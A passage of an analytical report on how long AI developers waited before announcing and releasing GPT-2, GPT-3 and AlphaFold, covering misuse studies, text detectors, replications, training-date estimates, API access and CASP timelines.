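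OpenAI treated the small improvement over the 774M model, which was already public, as a reason to publish the 1.5B model. This reasoning is sound but limited, because it can justify almost any release if each model differs only slightly from the one before. Credibility had risen more at the previous step, to the 774M model, which OpenAI published in August while saying that the Cornell results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

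The Cornell researchers were not wholly independent of OpenAI. When Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published their experiments in a political science journal, they disclosed that OpenAI had given them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Miles Brundage worked there. Kreps had paid for the research herself. The results were unflattering to a company that wanted its model to seem harmless, which is some reassurance about the researchers' independence.

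A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute in California tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. The researchers collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, meaning they trained it a little further on those texts. They then asked each copy to complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and fed the last sentence of each answer back in to get more text. They counted the distinctive words in about 50 outputs per copy and used an algorithm to sort the texts by topic. The outputs mostly fell into clear ideological groups and used the vocabulary of their sources.

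The copies' output was sometimes inconsistent. The white supremacist one produced several lines attacking Christianity and imperialism, apparently because one of the manifestos had quoted such arguments to rebut them. The study showed that someone with the weights and a folder of manifestos could produce endless text in the right style. It had not yet tested whether such text would recruit anyone, and the researchers were still planning a survey of readers.

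The other two partners, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, were still working on bias and on detection when the full model came out.

### Detectors and misuse

OpenAI spent part of the nine months building software to detect GPT-2's writing, because reliable detection would make it matter less who had the model. It tested the detectors on an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time. A simple detector that looked at words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely words at each step, its writing became more predictable, and the detector's accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, built on another language model, that was right about 95% of the time on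 text from the largest model.

A website could not have relied on a detector that was 95% accurate. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector mislabels 5% of each kind. It will correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts would be human-written.

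An opponent can make detection harder. OpenAI also tried using the original GPT-2 as a detector, judging each text by the probability the model assigned to it. This method was right 83% to 85% of the time on ordinary GPT-2 output, but only 76% of the time after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury group found that the detector built by Zellers's team performed much worse on the group's extremist texts. But that detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to keep relying mostly on other signs, such as an account's posting speed and connections.

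Detectors trained on the output of a large model also worked on the output of small ones, but detectors trained on a small model's output did worse on large ones. This mattered for staged release because researchers who had only the 124M model would have built detectors that did worse on the larger models. OpenAI partly solved this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples for each setting of all four models, including the two it was still holding back.

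The samples also weaken the argument that defenders needed the weights. Zellers's team had found that the best detector of a generator's text was the generator itself, and gave this as a reason to release such models. But OpenAI's best detector used a different kind of model, not built for writing text, and it beat detectors of the same size made from GPT-2. Defenders needed many samples, which OpenAI could supply without publishing the generator. Researchers who wanted to study bias or other quirks still needed the model, and most of them had to wait.

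OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those taking part seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

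This finding is reasonably good evidence about amateurs, but not about anyone else. OpenAI acknowledged that intelligence services do not plan on public forums, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. There was also little misuse of the full GPT-2 to find before November, because few people outside OpenAI had it.

### The copies

When OpenAI published the 774M model in August, it had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Replicating it took no new ideas, since OpenAI had published the design. Anyone could collect web pages for training, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. A professor at New York University had said at the start that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

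Zellers's team came close to that pace. It started work on a similar model, Grover, in April and published its paper in late May. Grover specialised in news and could write an article to fit a headline and web address supplied by the user. In the team's tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team kept the largest version off the internet, partly to avoid annoying colleagues who thought such models were dangerous, but Zellers emailed it to researchers who asked, checking them only by searching for their names on Google. The team also published the training code, which OpenAI had not done.

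In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never used the relevant software. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and some of the GPT-2 researchers called him the next day. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public. Leahy took the points seriously but still meant to publish.

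A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of far more advanced AI, then told Leahy that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm. But AI developers would one day have something dangerous, he argued, and they needed to be able to take their time over a release without others mocking or undercutting them. The list of misuses had not persuaded Leahy, but this argument about precedent changed his mind at once, and he kept the model private. The outcome mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because his model performed significantly worse than the original, as he acknowledged in an *Addendum*.

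Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no reply. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that no model as large as the full GPT-2 was publicly available, they published one. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that if two students without experience in language modelling could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models. On standard tests, their copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774M version.

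The students had adapted Grover's code. Zellers's team had withheld the largest Grover's weights, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but had published the code that OpenAI kept private. Within three months, others had used that code to train a model of their own. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output users could steer more easily, and Zellers's team released the largest Grover, reasoning that similar models were already available.

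All of these projects used Google's computers, at a time when OpenAI was asking the field to hold back. Google's cloud division gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of computing time and the Brown students $500,000 worth, most of which they wasted on failed variations. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the work with less than $10,000. He believed Google wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train such models, while its competitor NVIDIA was preparing software for the same purpose. The Google team asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

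### Did the delay buy time?

The public could download a comparable model 189 days after GPT-2's disclosure, so OpenAI's caution delayed general availability by about six months. OpenAI still kept to its schedule and withheld its own model for another 75 days, 264 in total, explaining in November that it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Shevlane estimates the delay for a malicious user at four to seven months. The lower figure presumably allows for someone persuading Zellers to share a copy of Grover.

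AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, correctly lists the Brown project as proof that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have built GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. But the people OpenAI found discussing misuse did not have those skills. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate abilities, who probably had no access to the model during the six months when it could not be downloaded.

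It is much less clear whether those months prevented any harm. There is no sign of a wave of GPT-2 propaganda after August or November 2019, when access was no longer an obstacle, so there was probably little to prevent. OpenAI could not have known this in February. By taking the precaution, it lost mainly goodwill, while researchers lost access to the model. The field gained two useful studies of readers, a test of extremist fine-tuning, a large set of samples, several detectors and a model contract. OpenAI could have commissioned most of this after a full release, but the results would have come too late to affect the decision.

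The precedent had more visible effects. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own version and announced in May that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, though it said it thought the danger was exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, which suggests that OpenAI had made an unrestricted release more embarrassing. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft also announced large language models and kept the weights. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep expensive models to themselves, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the restraint came from OpenAI's example.

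### Clark's second thoughts

In June 2024, Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, returned to the episode in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of itself would do with the model, because few organisations have such skills and misuse spread only when the tools became easy to use.

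Clark's timing was off. When GPT-2 came out, he said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* that the technology might be used for disinformation within one or two years if it matured. One well-documented case came more than four and a half years later. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from a site called DC Weekly and dated its adoption of a language model to 20 September 2023, because stray instructions to the model had ended up in the text. The site then more than doubled its daily output. This case closely resembles what OpenAI had described, though earlier ones may have left no such traces.

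Clark also regretted how little evidence OpenAI had offered. He wrote that it had run a study on synthetic news but had no experiment to support, for example, its claim about impersonation, and that this made its reasoning hard for others to trust. The critics of 2019 had a point here, because the Cornell and Middlebury studies, which could have supported the warning, came six to nine months after it.

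Clark's most surprising suggestion was that holding GPT-2 back had led to more copies. He thought people saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to correct it or prove it wrong, and he suspects fewer would have bothered if the weights had been available from the start. The copiers' accounts partly support him. Leahy said the air of mystery had made the project more attractive, and the Brown students set out to show that the barrier was low. But Google's free computing would have been available either way. More copies also doesn't mean that the capability spread sooner, because an immediate full release would have given everyone GPT-2 itself in February.

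Clark's last argument is that nobody can control a technology that becomes two hundred times cheaper in five years. He takes an estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019, doubles it to be safe, and compares it with about $500 in 2024, also doubled. This is convincing against any plan to withhold a GPT-2-class model permanently. But OpenAI had aimed for a delay of months, and the model's already low cost in 2019 limited that delay. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, cost far more to train, and OpenAI kept the weights private and gave outsiders access through an API.

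## GPT-3: months of delay before the paper, then 17 months of gated access

OpenAI disclosed GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, in a research paper that it had held back for months. On 11 June it opened an API through which selected outsiders could use the model, while everyone else joined a waitlist. It dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021, 525 days after the API opened, and never published the weights. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 early and then released it in stages. It waited longer to announce GPT-3, but let some outsiders use the full model within two weeks of the paper, on its own computers and under its own rules.

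*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights, 175 billion in all. Its novelty was that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the user's text, with no further training. A user might type "sea otter" with its French translation, then "cheese", and GPT-3 should continue with "fromage". It got 71% of one set of trivia questions right this way, beating systems trained specially for such questions, but it did much worse than those systems on other sets.

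### When training ended

OpenAI never published the date GPT-3 finished training, but the training data show the earliest it could have been. Most of the text came from monthly snapshots of the web covering 2016 to 2019. A help article from OpenAI gives a data cutoff of October 2019 for three of the smaller GPT-3 models the company sold. The article doesn't list the original 175-billion-weight model, but OpenAI probably trained the whole family on the same data. If those data run to the end of October, at most 210 days, or about seven months, passed between the end of training and the paper.

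It is easy to look up the wrong cutoff today, because OpenAI sold the original model as "davinci" and later replaced it with *davinci-002*. OpenAI's page for the replacement gives a cutoff of September 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper.

The other bound comes from Cameron, the OpenAI staff member who also described GPT-2's early days to Shevlane. Cameron said that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed the paper by months. If "months" means at least two, training had ended by 28 March 2020. This is one person's vague recollection, but Cameron was describing a deliberate decision about a finished model, which is harder to misremember than the date of an experiment.

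Cameron also recalled that OpenAI built an API for its own researchers, "probably" in early January 2020. If it gave them the full GPT-3 from the start, they had the model for almost five months before the public heard of it. But they may have started with a smaller model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and the second largest needed only about a fourteenth as much computing as the largest, so it could have been ready much sooner. The API may also have started with GPT-2, which staff had already been using as a chatbot on Slack.

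Two other sources point to early 2020, though neither is strong evidence. In February 2022, Shevlane wrote that GPT-3 had been trained "around two years" earlier. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists 2020 as the year of the training run. Patterson and colleagues got technical figures directly from OpenAI and may have got the year there too, or they may have used the year of the GPT-3 paper. If the whole run took place in 2020, the full model can't have been ready in early January.

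The GPT-3 paper describes a test of whether people could recognise machine-written news, for which OpenAI used articles that had appeared in early 2020. The test must have taken place after the articles appeared, but the model could have been finished well before then.

### Weeks or months of computing

The length of the training run helps to narrow the range, and one can estimate it from the amount of computing. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations per weight per token. Brown and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion tokens:

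**Total operations = 6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23**

OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 chips in a Microsoft data centre. It told Patterson and colleagues that each chip managed 24.6 trillion useful operations a second on GPT-3, about a fifth of its theoretical maximum. One chip would have needed roughly 148,000 days, or 400 years, so:

**Days of training ≈ 148,000 / number of chips**

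The number of chips is the main unknown. Patterson and colleagues used 10,000, based on an NVIDIA press release, but noted that 1,000 chips could have done the same work in 20 weeks. The table assumes that OpenAI started training on 1 November 2019, right after the data cutoff, and that the run was not interrupted.

| V100 chips | Length of run | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 days | Mid-November 2019 |
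| 5,000 | 30 days | About 1 December 2019 |
| 2,000 | 74 days | Mid-January 2020 |
| 1,000 | 148 days | Late March 2020 |

The real dates were probably later, since OpenAI first had to filter 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. To have the full model by 10 January, it would have needed at least 2,100 chips running continuously from the start of November. That is possible if the cluster was close to the size NVIDIA suggested. With 1,000 chips, OpenAI could have finished about two months before the paper at the earliest.

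The assumed speed of the chips matters as much as their number. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy that training uses, estimates that about 310 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in 90 days, assuming every chip ran at its theoretical maximum speed. At the speed OpenAI measured, 310 chips would have taken nearly 16 months and finished well after the GPT-3 paper came out.

So the training run took between two weeks and five months, and OpenAI probably finished GPT-3 between December 2019 and March 2020. The intervals below use the wider range, from the end of October 2019 to 28 March 2020.

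| Event | Date | Shortest time since training end | Longest time since training end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 28 May 2020 | 61 days | 210 days |
| Gated access | 11 June 2020 | 75 days | 224 days |
| General access | 18 November 2021 | 600 days | 749 days |
| Publication of weights | Never | – | – |

### Why OpenAI held the paper back

Cameron connected the delay with "AGI stuff". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. Cameron didn't explain further, but Shevlane writes that people concerned about AGI commonly worry that someone will build it before researchers know how to make it safe. On this view, it is dangerous to publish a paper showing that a much bigger model is much more capable, because competitors would learn from it what to build next.

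Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student and was trying to replicate GPT-3, held this view strongly. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought it silly to just make models bigger, and that this had usefully slowed progress. He said OpenAI "just torched all of that". If he is right, the paper's release date is the important one, because competitors didn't need to use the model to learn that making models bigger worked.

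OpenAI also tried to draw less attention to the paper. Cameron described the aim as "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper discusses the model's weaknesses at length and does not prominently feature samples of its writing. OpenAI published no blog post, and the authors announced the paper on Twitter. OpenAI's *gpt-3* (2020) page on GitHub offered unfiltered samples, test data and statistics, but not the model.

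Cameron didn't think a few months mattered much, and waiting was stressful because another laboratory might have published first. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 sooner because of that fear. With GPT-3, it accepted the risk, at least for a while.

Ordinary work accounted for some of the wait. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on dozens of sets of questions and recruited 718 people for the main experiments with short news articles. They also found that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training data. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they left out the worst-affected tests and analysed the effect on the others. This work would take weeks even for a developer in a hurry, and nobody has said how much of the delay was deliberate.

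Concern about misuse, OpenAI's public reason for holding back GPT-2, seems to have played a smaller part with GPT-3. OpenAI had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and since the spring of 2019 it had found few experiments with language models and no successful use. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, though they called GPT-3's ability to write several convincing paragraphs a "concerning milestone".

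### From an internal tool to a waitlist

The API began as a convenience for OpenAI's staff. According to Cameron, researchers had noticed that they learned more about their large models when more colleagues could try them. People soon realised that the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron mentioned a "slight incentive" to make money and the benefit of showing Microsoft that OpenAI could do so.

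A model of this size is hard to run, even after training. Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview from a company that sells AI computing, calculates that 175 billion weights at four bytes each take up 700 gigabytes. The largest graphics processor it mentions had 48 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would have needed 15 of them. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of four halves the requirement, but the model must still be split across many chips, which have to exchange results for every token. A product must also respond quickly enough to keep customers from giving up, and serve many of them at once.

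OpenAI has said very little about how it solved this. Its launch post mentions "many speed and throughput improvements", and the GPT-3 paper credits six people with making the company's clusters run the largest models efficiently. There is no public record of how long the work took. If the internal API dates from January, OpenAI probably did much of the work while it was holding back the paper, which would explain how it could launch the product only 14 days after the paper.

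Private beta users could send the API any text and receive a continuation. OpenAI named some of them on launch day, including Reddit, the education company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had tested GPT-2. Some of them presumably had access before 11 June, so gated access began no later than that date. Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* page gives 28 May as the release date, but the public could only read about the model that day.

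The paper's quiet launch kept attention low for about seven weeks. In mid-July, early users of the API began posting what they had made, and demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software spread especially widely. Shevlane collected some 63,000 tweets and found that mentions of GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. Google searches peaked the same week. Most people therefore heard of GPT-3 through a few hundred words of someone else's output, before they could try it themselves.

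Customers who had been given access to experiment still needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to the public. Academics applied through a separate programme, which by September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and could accept very few of them. OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021, so people in supported countries could sign up and start at once. OpenAI attributed the change to progress on safety. It may also have had more computing capacity by then, or more reason to want customers.

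### Why an API changed the case for waiting

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, so its main precaution is to wait. An API lets the developer start with a few users, watch what they do and cut off those who cause trouble. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) called API access "inherently safer" than publishing a model whose harmful uses might only become clear later. OpenAI also said sales would pay for research, and the model was too expensive for most organisations to run themselves.

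Access through an API also dealt with a weakness in GPT-2's staged release, in which OpenAI had judged the risk of a large model from the behaviour of small ones. OpenAI could now study the large model itself, with a limited number of users. It could also refuse one application without refusing everyone. A tool that produces unlimited text on any subject is easy to misuse for propaganda, for instance, so OpenAI favoured applications that limited the length or topic of the output, or had a person check it. It promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

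The launch post describes what OpenAI planned to do but gives no figures on how much misuse the company caught. Robin, another OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, admitted that an openly available model of similar quality would undercut OpenAI's rules, because people with malicious purposes would use it instead.

For most users the API was also the practical choice. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. Owning the machines was the expensive part, and the API let thousands of customers share them. The academics who had asked for GPT-2's weights could now run many of their experiments without their own cluster, but they couldn't study the model's internals. Leahy wanted the weights for that reason. He had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, but he thought researchers needed to examine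 how GPT-3 worked to prepare for more dangerous successors.

### The dispute over selling GPT-3

Selling GPT-3 as a product undid some of the caution taken with the paper. The researchers had hoped to avoid attention, but OpenAI needed publicity to attract customers. The demonstrations in July were much easier to understand than anything in the paper, and they reached far more people.

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, who had designed and led the research on GPT-3. He and several colleagues, including his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic. Shevlane reports that many onlookers blamed the departures on OpenAI's commercial incentives, which they thought conflicted with reducing AI risks, and that they usually cited the GPT-3 API as an example. When he wrote, those who left had not publicly criticised OpenAI.

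Critics of the API argued that publicity and profits would draw other companies into building bigger models, and that a laboratory with customers would find it harder to slow down. Its defenders saw it as the next step after GPT-2's staged release. Robin called it "unfinished business from GPT-2", a way to let people use a model without losing control of it. Shevlane, who describes both views, notes that blocking misuse and charging money require the same control over access. It is therefore hard to tell from the API's design which purpose mattered more to OpenAI.

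Both arguments can be right, because they are largely about different dangers. An API gives a developer a good way to stop customers from producing spam, so someone worried mainly about misuse could reasonably welcome the GPT-3 API. But an API does nothing to stop competitors from noticing that large models are impressive and that people will pay for them, so someone worried about a race towards AGI could reasonably wish that OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself.

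It is less clear that this disagreement caused the departures. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, in which Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman fought over control of the language model projects. Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence on them and often felt sidelined himself. The account also describes differences over caution and growth, but it does not single out the API. So far, the main evidence for a dispute over commercial release is that the timing fits.

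### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's control over GPT-3 depended on how soon others could build a similar model. The method was public and close to GPT-2's, but GPT-3 had needed over 100 times as much computing power as GPT-2, an obstacle Shevlane calls a "compute moat". GPT-3 was also harder to engineer. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared building such models to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. Inside OpenAI, Cameron thought the moat was "tiny" and would last a year at best.

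Leahy had copied GPT-2 alone, but he tried to copy GPT-3 with EleutherAI, a volunteer group in which he was a leading member. He thought five to ten good engineers could solve the technical problems. The group used free computing from Google, as Leahy had for GPT-2, but Google couldn't spare enough chips for long enough, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware. EleutherAI would test the hardware and could publish the resulting model for free. In April 2021 Leahy was still waiting, because a global chip shortage had delayed CoreWeave's order of several hundred processors.

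EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion weights in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. The second was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Companies with their own computers built larger models sooner.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Date | Time since GPT-3 paper | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 months | Largest version kept private |
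| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | October 2021 | 16 months | Kept private |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | 20 months | Anyone could download it |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 months | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research group | 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 months | Anyone could download it |

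Size is only a rough guide to quality, and the models differed in other ways. PanGu-α worked mainly in Chinese, for instance, and BLOOM in dozens of languages. But the table suggests that Cameron's estimate was about right for a large company and much too short for everyone else. The public could download a model comparable to GPT-2 after 189 days, but had to wait about four times as long for one the size of GPT-3.

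OpenAI's lead also depended on the owners of the early copies choosing not to publish them. If Huawei had put its largest model online in April 2021, the lead would have lasted less than a year, no matter how much computing GPT-3 had required. Two smaller companies, AI21 and Cohere, trained similar models and sold access through APIs with rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 followed OpenAI so closely that its own name in its terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter.

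OpenAI dropped its waitlist about eight months before BLOOM came out, so it wasn't responding to the release of a free equivalent. A free copy would have been of little use to most people on the waitlist anyway, because Leahy estimated that the hardware needed just to run a model of GPT-3's size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

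## AlphaFold, 2018 to 2022

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on 30 November 2020, at least 101 days after it had the final version working. It published the full method, code and weights 227 days later, on 15 July 2021, so outsiders could run the program themselves, whereas OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. DeepMind also eventually released AlphaFold 2's predictions for almost every catalogued protein. A scientific contest with a fixed timetable set the announcement date, so the wait before the announcement is easier to measure than it is for the language models.

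### Protein shapes and a blind test

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take years. By late 2020 they had catalogued about 180 million sequences and only about 170,000 shapes. In principle the sequence should determine the shape, and researchers had spent some 50 years trying to compute the shape from the sequence.

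In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some may have already known the structures they were predicting, which Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, call "postdiction". To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found or will soon find, but have not made public. They post the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Assessors who know the teams only by number then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

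The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT:

**GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4**

P1 is the percentage of amino acids predicted to within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70% within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. A score of 50 means the overall shape is roughly right. Moult regards a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results, since experiments have errors too.

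Teams submit their predictions to CASP in the summer, but CASP publishes the results just before a conference in late autumn, so any winning system is months old by the time the public hears of it. According to CASP, the regular season in 2018 ended on 31 July and the conference opened on 1 December, 123 days later. In 2020 the gap was 101 days, from 21 August to 30 November.

### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, in the 13th round (CASP13). Its program, now usually called AlphaFold 1, compared each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network used these patterns to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids, and a separate procedure bent the chain until its distances fitted the predictions.

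*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold 1 produced highly accurate structures for 24 of 43 difficult protein sections, against 14 for the next best method. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on the same problem, estimated that AlphaFold 1 was about two years of progress, or one normal CASP round, ahead of the runner-up, but he warned readers to be very skeptical of that figure.

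The network took about five days to train. DeepMind copied its training data in mid-March 2018, so training can't have ended before then. The first CASP13 sequences came out on 1 May, but DeepMind switched to a newly trained network partway through the season, and that later network is the one in the paper. It finished training between 16 March and 31 July, so the wait until the conference was between 123 and 260 days.

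DeepMind announced AlphaFold when the results came out, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind builds an AI that can predict how proteins fold* (2018) reported on 3 December. DeepMind had kept AlphaGo's result secret until a journal published the paper, but CASP had already checked AlphaFold's result, and DeepMind held back only the details for the journal. *Nature* published them on 15 January 2020, 410 days after the conference opened, although a shorter account had appeared in CASP's journal issue in 2019.

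On the day the *Nature* paper came out, DeepMind's blog post *AlphaFold* (2020) pointed readers to the code from CASP13. Outsiders could run the network on the CASP13 proteins but not on other proteins, because DeepMind did not release the software that prepared the inputs. DeepMind said this software depended too closely on the company's internal systems. David Silver had given a similar reason for not releasing AlphaGo's code.

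The missing software probably mattered little. Other researchers had built their own versions by January 2020, one of them open source. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that, by that summer, other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 and automatic prediction servers, some of them public, roughly matched the best results of 2018.

### AlphaFold 2 before the announcement

For the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind built a new network. It still compares related proteins, but it predicts the positions of the atoms directly instead of predicting distances that another procedure turns into a structure. It then feeds its output back through the network several times to refine the structure.

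A data cutoff can be a misleading guide to when training ended, as it is for AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model was trained on protein structures released up to 30 April 2018, the day before CASP13 began, presumably to keep the CASP13 proteins for testing. But the team also looked up related sequences during training in a database version labelled as the first of 2020, so training can't have ended before January 2020. The wait before the announcement was therefore at most 334 days, compared with a maximum of 945 days if counted from the structure cutoff.

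Based on the contest's schedule, DeepMind had a working network at least 175 days before the announcement. CASP postponed its first sequences from mid-April 2020 to 18 May because of the pandemic, which gave every team another month. Predictions were usually due within three weeks, so DeepMind needed a working network by 8 June at the latest.

DeepMind kept improving the network during the contest. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that one researcher ran the system each week and checked the predictions, most of which needed no intervention. The network had been trained on stretches of 256 amino acids, and parts of its prediction for the full chain of one 2,180-amino-acid protein came out barely folded. The team first assembled a better prediction by hand from separately predicted pieces. It then trained the network further on stretches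 of 384, which fixed the problem, and used the improved version for later proteins.

The improved version finished training sometime between 18 May and 21 August, 101 to 196 days before the announcement. The main run that preceded it finished 175 to 334 days before the announcement.

A few outsiders learned of the results early. At an online meeting in August 2020, the organisers and assessors discussed the extraordinary predictions of "group 427", whose identity they did not know. Nick Grishin, an assessor, said the group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues, also assessors, proposed a test using a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without working out its shape, so nobody could have looked up the answer. Starting from group 427's prediction, they solved it easily.

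The public learned on 30 November that group 427 was AlphaFold 2. Its median score was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. About two thirds of its predictions were as good as experimental structures, and other groups did better on only four proteins. Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single proteins. Lupas and colleagues largely agreed but pointed out that biologists also need to know how proteins move and what they bind to.

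A failure at CASP is harder to hide than a loss in AlphaGo's private games would have been, because teams submit their predictions before they know the result and the organisers publish all of them. A team might still hide a failure by registering anonymously, which CASP13 had begun to allow.

### From the announcement to the code

On the day of the results, DeepMind published another post, *AlphaFold* (2020), with a diagram and a few paragraphs on the method. John Jumper, who led the work, gave a talk at the conference. In the post, DeepMind promised a peer-reviewed paper "in due course" and said it was exploring how to provide broader access, but it did not promise code. In May 2021, Lupas and colleagues could still describe only what DeepMind had revealed of the method.

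The table divides the wait for each program into stages, starting from the end of the regular CASP season.

| Stage | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of season to conference | 123 days | 101 days |
| Conference to submission of the *Nature* paper | 122 days | 162 days |
| Submission to acceptance | 252 days | 62 days |
| Acceptance to publication | 36 days | 3 days |
| Total | 533 days | 328 days |

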